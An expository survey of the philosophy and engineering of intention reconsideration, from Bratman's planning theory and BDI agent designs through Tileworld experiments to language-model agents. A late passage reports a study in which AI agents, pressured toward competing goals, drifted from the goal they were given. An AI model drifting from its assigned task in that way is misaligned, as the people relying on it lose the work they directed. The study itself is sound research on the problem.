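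The proposal is plausible but unproven. Its evidence comes from general research on memory and learning, in which nobody followed an intention from when a person formed it to when she dropped it. Someone whose career plan has faded may also have reconsidered it several times in passing and forgotten doing so.

### Telling the accounts apart

A direct test of valuationism would compare people who now value an action equally but differ in whether they decided on it earlier. Suppose that on Thursday Ana and a neighbour value posting a letter equally, but only Ana decided on Monday to post it. The planning theory predicts that Ana is more likely than the neighbour to have a stamp, to turn down a lift that doesn't pass a postbox, and to post the letter. If Monday's decision made no difference to these outcomes, the case for valuationism would be much stronger. Such a test would be difficult in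 practice because asking people how much they value an action may lead them to reconsider it.

Experimenters could also gradually improve the option that a person has rejected. If people weigh its value at each choice, every improvement should make them slightly more likely to switch. If their intention filters it out, small improvements should have no effect, but a large one should make them reconsider. In the dot game, players switched more often as the difference in distance grew. Weighing would produce this pattern, but so would filtering if each player had a different threshold, because the average switching rate would still rise smoothly. The test therefore requires many choices from each person.

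*Beyond Deliberation* makes a prediction that follows from neither theory alone. As an intention becomes more general in memory, a person should start to consider options she used to exclude, even if she values them no differently. The woman who once wanted one particular job might now consider a similar one in another city. To test this, researchers would have to record how much she values both jobs when she decides, then ask her again weeks later, along with which jobs she would consider. The restaurant game can't test this because its players act on their intentions within seconds of forming them.

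## How software agents keep and revise plans

A programmer who wants a machine to keep to its plans has to specify when it should reconsider them, whereas philosophers can leave it a little vague when Ana should reconsider posting her letter. In 1988 Bratman published a design for such a machine with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two researchers in artificial intelligence. Most AI planning programs of the time were built to work out a complete plan and then carry it out, on the assumption that nothing would change during the planning. Decision theory offered ways to choose the best of several options, but it took the options as given and assumed that choosing took no time or computation. Bratman and his colleagues wanted a machine that could find means to its ends and weigh alternatives while the world around it changed.

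Their design became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture) and was an early example of the *BDI* family, named for belief, desire and intention. In these designs, a program "believes" a statement only in the sense that it stores the statement and uses it as true, and it "intends" an action only in the sense that the action is on its list of adopted plans. The designs do not depend on whether the program has a mind.

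### One option's way through the 1988 design

The machine stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for getting things done. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has to fix a terminal with a blank screen. Because picture tubes often burn out, Rosie plans to replace the tube and brings a new one. When it arrives, it finds that somebody has turned the contrast all the way down.

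1. A component called the *opportunity analyser* proposes options when the robot's beliefs about its surroundings change. It now proposes turning up the contrast. (A separate component, the *means-end reasoner*, proposes options when an adopted plan has a gap.)
2. The *compatibility filter*, the design's version of Bratman's filter of admissibility, checks the option against Rosie's plans. Fixing the screen with the contrast knob conflicts with fixing it by replacing the tube, so the option fails.
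3. The *filter override* runs alongside the filter and holds a list of conditions under which an option gets through anyway. Suppose one condition is that a repair would save the cost of a new part. The contrast knob meets it, so the plan to replace the tube is open for reconsideration.
4. *Deliberation* weighs the two repairs. Turning the knob wins, and the new intention replaces the old one.

The override only triggers deliberation, after which Rosie could still have chosen the tube. An option that passes the compatibility filter goes straight to deliberation, whether or not it triggers the override. If an option fails the filter and meets none of the override's conditions, Rosie does not consider it further.

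The filter has to be quick, so it might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the robot's plans, or "clogged" and block options that don't.

For an option that fails the filter, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the override reopens the plan and whether reopening it is worth the time:

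| | Reconsidering is worth its cost | Reconsidering isn't worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The override reopens the plan** | *Useful deliberation.* Rosie turns up the contrast and saves a tube. | *Wasted deliberation.* The old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length, and either keeps its plan or gains less than the comparison cost. |
| **The override leaves the plan alone** | *Missed opportunity.* There is a slightly better tube in the room, and comparing the two would have been easy. | *Useful persistence.* The tube in the room is worse, or it is slightly better but comparing the two would have held up more important jobs. |

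Bratman and colleagues call the robot "cautious" in the top row and "bold" in the bottom row. No override can always keep it out of the two bad cells. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up, but it will then waste time deliberating about some very old tubes that it ought to replace anyway. If tubes are much alike, it should ignore spares, though it will sometimes miss a better one. Making the override stricter reduces wasted deliberation but causes the robot to miss more chances. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a robot might eventually adjust this itself, raising its thresholds when it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices too many missed chances.

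Useful persistence includes Bratman's "not-worth-it" cases, which the designers don't count against the robot. But the designers left open which conditions should trigger the override, and those conditions would have to capture most of what Bratman says about reasonable reconsideration.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Other researchers tried to say precisely what it is for a program to be committed. The best-known attempt came from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted to specify how an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions should fit together, partly by making explicit when it may drop a goal. Their central notion is a *persistent goal*. In symbols, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* when:

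P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ means "from now on, always". In words, three things have to be true:

- The agent has the goal that *p* will be true later.
- The agent believes that *p* isn't true yet.
- Before the agent drops the goal, it will come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

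If Ana has a persistent goal that her letter be in the post, she will give up the goal only once she believes that she has posted the letter or that she never can. Cohen and Levesque say that an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, immediately beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Frankfurt's robber intends to spill his drink, but his nerves make him spill it. He doesn't fulfil his intention if the spill takes him by surprise, though he might if he sees his hand shaking and realises what is about to happen.

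This definition makes Ana fanatical, because she has to keep pursuing her goal of posting the letter as long as she can still post it, even after the council announces that it will demolish her building. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a second kind of persistent goal, which is relative to a further condition *q*. It adds BEL(*x*, ¬*q*) to the beliefs that allow the agent to drop the goal. If *q* is "the building will still be there next year", Ana can drop the goal of posting the letter when she hears about the demolition.

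A common objection is that nothing restricts *q*. If *q* is "I still feel like it", an agent can drop its goal on a whim and still satisfy the definition, and if *q* is a logical truth, a consistent agent is a fanatic again. The formula can therefore describe almost any degree of commitment, but it doesn't specify which degree is reasonable, which was Bratman's question. The designer has to answer that question by choosing *q*, much as the 1988 paper left the designer to choose the contents of the override.

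The persistence clause has another odd consequence, because it concerns what the agent will do later. Suppose Ana drops her plan on Wednesday for no reason. Then the clause was false of her on Monday, so she had no persistent goal that day and didn't intend to post the letter. It would be more natural to say that she intended to post it and then abandoned her intention badly. A definition that requires agents to manage an intention well in order to have it can't describe people or programs that have intentions and mismanage them.

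### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

One can avoid this by separating what an intention is from the rules for keeping it. *Intention is commitment with expectation* explains that some logics of agency define intention in terms of other attitudes, as Cohen and Levesque do, while others take it as basic. The leading example of the second approach is Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), which gives intentions equal status with beliefs and goals, and then compares rules for how long an agent keeps them.

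Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Something is *optional* if it happens along at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens along all of them. Their paper *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* describes Phil, an American congressman who could defend his seat, run for the Senate or retire. Retirement is a branch in the tree of what Phil believes he can do, but he has no interest in it, so it isn't in the smaller tree of his goals. After weighing the chances and payoffs, he commits himself to some of the remaining branches, and these make up the tree of his intentions. Rao and Georgeff call the requirement that these trees nest *strong realism*, and it means that an agent can only intend what it also has as a goal and believes to be possible. But an agent needn't intend everything it thinks inevitable.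 Someone who believes that fillings always hurt can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain.

An agent that intends to bring about φ then follows one of three strategies:

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has achieved φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
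| Open-minded | it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer has φ as a goal it could reach | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

The sign ◇ means "eventually". Suppose Ana hears on Wednesday that a strike has closed the postal service for good. A single-minded Ana drops her intention to post the letter, but a blindly committed Ana can't. She has to reject the news, because strong realism requires her to believe that what she intends is possible. If Ana hears about the demolition instead, she can still post the letter, so a single-minded Ana carries on. Only an open-minded Ana can drop the intention, provided she no longer has the goal of renewing her lease.

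The open-minded strategy is closest to how sensible people behave, but it makes keeping an intention depend on keeping a goal and gives no rule for when to drop the goal. Rao and Georgeff also define "until" so that the awaited event may never come, which lets an agent keep an intention for ever without acting on it. Akerlof, who put off sending his friend's box every morning for eight months, met all three standards. To exclude endless delay, Rao and Georgeff need to add the axiom that an agent eventually stops having each intention.

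### Commitment to a time

Delay is a natural problem for a theory in which commitment is only to a goal, because a goal such as "the letter is posted" has no date. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, make the date part of the intention. They begin with Bobby, a household robot that goes through three versions of its software:

- The first drops whatever it is doing when a new order arrives. Sent out for beer, it turns back to clean the house, then leaves the cleaning to clear snow off a car.
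- The second leaves every job until just before the deadline. An open bridge delays it on the way to the shop, which has closed when it gets there.
- The third puts jobs into a timetable but can't move them. It is due to go shopping at two. When it gets an order at noon to clean the house, it cleans for three hours, misses its shopping slot and never cooks the dinner.

In the theory, an intention is a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and the time for it. The program stores its intentions in one database and its beliefs in another, and a separate planner supplies new entries. *Strong beliefs* are independent of the program's intentions. *Weak beliefs* are what it can conclude by assuming it will carry out its intentions. If Ana were such a program, "the last collection is at half past six" would be a strong belief, and "my landlord will have the letter by Saturday" would be a weak one.

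For van Zee and colleagues, a program that intends an action weakly believes that the results will follow, but it needn't believe that the preconditions will hold. It only has to avoid believing that they won't. On Monday, Ana can intend to post the letter on Thursday without yet believing that she will have a stamp. This is close to Alonso's idea that people rely on things they don't believe. The rule about preconditions also requires less than means-end coherence does, since Ana could keep assuming that a stamp will turn up and never plan to get one.

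The two databases are coherent as long as the program weakly believes that it could carry out all its intended actions together. In another example, Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not for both:

◇₀ do(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀ do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁)

Here ◇₀ stands for "it is possible at time 0 that", so the formula means that Bobby can buy food at time 0 and can buy equipment at time 1, but can't do both. Checking each purchase's preconditions separately would miss this conflict, so the logic needs preconditions for sequences of actions as well as for single ones.

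When the planner sends a new intention, the database has to add it without changing any strong beliefs, so it may have to drop older intentions. A new belief can also force it to drop intentions. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it has to drop the intention to buy food, then the weak belief that there will be something to cook, and then any plans that depended on that belief.

The coherence test can be too easy to pass, a complication that Van Zee and colleagues raise themselves. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank at time 1. The test covers only what is possible, so the two intentions pass, and the database may now imply that Bobby will rob the bank. A person who noticed what her plans required would normally treat the robbery as a reason to drop one of them. The theory also applies only after someone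 has decided to accept a new intention, so it explains how to revise a plan but not when to reconsider one.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers could study when to reconsider a plan by comparing programs. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a testbed for this in 1990. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot that moves about a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably while it works.

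Their robot used a version of the 1988 design. To deliberate, it could estimate the value of a hole by dividing the points for filling it by a rough measure of the work involved:

value = points ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles it needs)

The override was simpler. It reopened the robot's plan if a new hole was worth more points than the current one by at least a set margin. Suppose a robot is heading for a 4-point hole two steps away, which needs one tile that lies a step from the hole. The hole's value is 4 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1. A 6-point hole then appears four steps away and needs two tiles, which lie one and two steps from it. With a margin of 1 point, the override reopens the plan, but the new hole's value is only 6 ÷ (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.6, so the robot keeps its plan and has wasted time deliberating. If another 4-point hole then opens one step away,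 with a tile beside it, its value is about 1.3. The override doesn't reopen the plan, because the new hole isn't worth more points, and the robot misses a better option.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They varied how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning again, instead of using an override. A *cautious* agent replanned after every step, a *bold* agent replanned only when it had finished its plan, and others fell in between. These words describe a fixed policy here, whereas in 1988 they described what a robot did on one occasion. Cariani would rather call the bold agents "stubborn". Kinny and Georgeff also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. They measured an agent's *effectiveness*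 as its score divided by the highest score it could have got.

Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because there was little new to find out and they lost no time looking for it. When the world changed very quickly, cautious agents did better, as long as planning took little time. The speed of change at which cautious agents gained the advantage depended on how long planning took.

A much simpler model than theirs, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, a step takes one tick of the clock, and another hole is always available, also ten steps away. A bold agent plans once, walks ten steps and finds out on arrival whether the hole is still there. A cautious agent plans before each step and picks a new hole as soon as its target vanishes. The table gives the average number of holes each reaches in 100 ticks:

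| Chance per tick that the target vanishes | Planning takes 0.1 ticks: bold | Planning takes 0.1 ticks: cautious | Planning takes 1 tick: bold | Planning takes 1 tick: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

When planning takes little time, the cautious agent spends about one extra tick on each hole but avoids long walks to holes that have gone. It takes the lead somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent. When planning takes as long as a step, the cautious agent needs 20 ticks to reach a hole instead of 11, and by then the hole has often gone. Both agents do worse as change gets faster, but the bold one stays ahead.

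Pollack later repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent had more to deliberate about because it also had to buy fuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The agents ranged from one that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

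The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. The advantage wasn't statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options, so ignoring them saves more time. But an agent in a fast world completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good option it ignores matters more.

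These results all show that commitment can help an agent and that the rate of change matters, but they differ on whether caution works better in fast-changing worlds. Differences in set-up probably explain this. Pollack's agents had more complicated choices to make, and her version of filtering let an option through if it was important enough, so a committed agent didn't have to keep walking to a hole that had vanished. The results support Bratman's view that how stable a planner's intentions should be depends on its circumstances. They can't show how stable Ana's should be, since nobody has measured how fast her world changes or how much she loses by spending a minute on thought.

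### Deciding whether to deliberate

In the early experiments, the designer fixed an agent's boldness in advance. An agent that moves between surroundings that change slowly and ones that change quickly would do better to adjust its boldness. From about 2000, Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons worked on agents that could do this. They treated reconsideration as a separate decision problem, in which the agent chooses between deliberating again and continuing with its plan. The idea came from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald on when a program should stop calculating and act.

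Wooldridge and Parsons had already described an ideal agent that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. By Bratman's standards, this agent still deliberates too much, because some changes aren't worth the time spent deliberating.

A real agent has to estimate whether deliberating is worthwhile. In one design for Tileworld, which Schut and colleagues published in 2004, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by an estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for, it keeps its plan. Suppose that hole is six steps away and the average distance is twelve. If the agent estimates that one new hole has appeared, the result is twelve, so it keeps its plan. If it estimates four, the result is three, so it deliberates again.

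Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates, because they leave out how many points the holes are worth and how near the new ones are. He also objects more generally to describing such a comparison as reasoning about reasoning. The agent is running a quick test on its surroundings, and one could equally say that it is reacting to a few salient features of them. That seems right about this design, and it brings the design closer to Bratman's view that people mostly reconsider, or don't, out of habit. But whether the test works matters more than how it is described, and a rough test could still work well.

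### Cariani on what should get past the filter

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani returns to a question that the 1988 paper left open, which is what should trigger the override. He notes that later work either didn't address this or replaced the override with something else, such as reconsidering after a fixed number of steps. Counting steps takes no account of what has changed. An agent heading for a 7-point hole needn't reconsider when a 2-point hole appears, however many steps it has taken, but perhaps it should when a 9-point hole appears.

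Pollack and Ringuette's rule reopens a plan when an alternative would score more points by a set margin, but the rule is tied to one game. Cariani rejects the obvious generalisation, that a plan should be reopened when an alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall. Applying that rule would require the agent to compare its options overall, which is already deliberation.

He proposes that the override should look only at *known determinants* of desirability. These are the separate factors that make an option better or worse, in so far as the agent can tell at little or no cost how the option does on them. In Tileworld they might be points and distance. An option gets past the filter if, for at least one known determinant *d*,

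*d*(alternative) − *d*(current plan) > τ

where τ is a threshold that can differ from one determinant to another. If the agent is heading for a 5-point hole and a 7-point hole appears, the difference is 2, and the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below that.

Ana could use the same rule on the flats in the estate agent's window. Each advertisement gives the rent and the street, so she can compare those at a glance. She can't see whether the neighbours are noisy, so noise doesn't count until she has decided to look into it. If her threshold is a saving of £100 a month, a flat that costs £30 less won't make her reconsider the lease, but one that costs £200 less will.

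Cariani adds that the agent should compare a new option only with its existing answer to the same question. Ana would compare a new flat with her decision about where to live, not her plan to see the dentist. If her plans leave a question open, she will get to it when it matters through the ordinary process of filling gaps, so she doesn't need the override.

He also suggests that an agent needn't use these factors when it deliberates. It could deliberate with its real preferences and keep a rough model of them for the override to consult, much as some programs explain an opaque algorithm's decisions by building a simpler imitation of it. He thinks that if this works for machines, it probably belongs in the theory of human planning too.

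The rule is quick and covers many tasks, and its mistakes are easy to understand. But it can reopen a plan because an option is much better on a single factor. In Tileworld, a 1-point hole right beside the agent is much closer than its current target, so the agent may stop to consider every such hole it passes. The rule can also exclude a better option. A flat that is £90 cheaper, slightly nearer to work and slightly larger may fall short of every threshold and still be clearly better overall.

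Cariani discusses a case of this second sort. An agent has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a 3-point hole ten steps away when a 1-point hole opens five steps away. The new hole is obviously the better choice, but neither the points nor the distance need pass a threshold. He replies that reaching 100 can count as a determinant in its own right. It can, but a designer can add such a factor only for a case they have foreseen, and the override is there to handle unforeseen cases.

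The rule is also designed for new options, but other things often upset plans. The news that the council will demolish Ana's building makes her plan pointless, even though it doesn't give her a better option. Some other process has to deal with such news, and the 1988 paper likewise handles plans that have become impossible separately from the override. Cariani says his rule still needs to be tested against its rivals in simulations.

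### When language-model agents should replan

The newest agents use a language model, a program trained to produce text, to choose each action and write plans in ordinary sentences. Such an agent can write a new plan before every step, and a popular prompting method makes it reason before each action. This makes it a cautious agent in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. Some recent experiments test whether this caution helps.

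In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested how often software agents should plan. One of their test environments was Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. On long tasks, agents did worse if they planned before every action than if they planned less often, but never planning also hurt their performance. The researchers then trained models to decide when to plan. The trained agents learned from fewer examples and reached harder objectives in the game.

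This resembles the Tileworld result, but the explanation can't be quite the same. A hole may vanish while a Tileworld agent is thinking, whereas Crafter waits for the player's next move. Extra planning therefore uses computing time but doesn't make the agent miss opportunities in the game. If it still makes the agent play worse, that is probably because each new plan differs a little from the last and the agent finishes none of them. Holton made a related point about people, that reviewing a plan unnecessarily can make it worse.

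Frequent replanning worked better on websites. In *Plan-and-Act*, also from 2025, Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues used one model to write plans and another to carry them out, on tasks such as finding an order in an online shop. When the first model wrote a single plan at the start, the agent completed about 44 per cent of the tasks. When the model revised the plan after every step, the agent completed about 54 per cent. An agent can't read a page until it opens it, so a plan made at the start relies on guesses about what the page contains. The two findings are compatible if the best frequency depends on how much each step reveals. But the experiments used different models, training and tasks, so that explanation is a conjecture.

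In both experiments the agent revised its means but kept its task, as Ana does when she finds one postbox taped up and looks for another. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues studied whether agents keep the task itself. They gave agents a goal, exposed them to pressures towards a competing one, and measured how far they drifted. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as the text they were working from grew longer and they became more inclined to continue its patterns. This looks more like an intention fading from memory than like reconsideration, since nothing had prompted the agent to reopen the question. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures may no longer be typical.

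Other work proposes giving these agents something like the older designs. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures, including BDI, with eight general systems for running language-model agents and 42 more specialised ones. They say BDI's commitment and reconsideration are meant to prevent goal drift and endless replanning over long tasks. They graded how far modern systems had adopted each mechanism, from having only a similar name to having a rule that improves with experience.

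Their grades distinguish a stored record of an intention from a rule that acts on it. An agent can store its goal in a file and still do something else, because nothing makes it check the file before taking up a new option. In the 1988 design, the filter enforced that check. Fan and Lan found modern versions of the separate parts, but no system in their sample that combined a persistent intention, conditions for reconsidering it, and a way to change the agent's method while it was running.

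They recommend building that combination and testing it against the closest existing system. They do not claim that it would improve performance, and they report that nobody has yet checked their grading independently. A fair test would also need to vary how fast the agent's surroundings change and how long replanning takes, since an agent with a strict filter could do well in one setting and badly in another, as the bold agents did in Tileworld.
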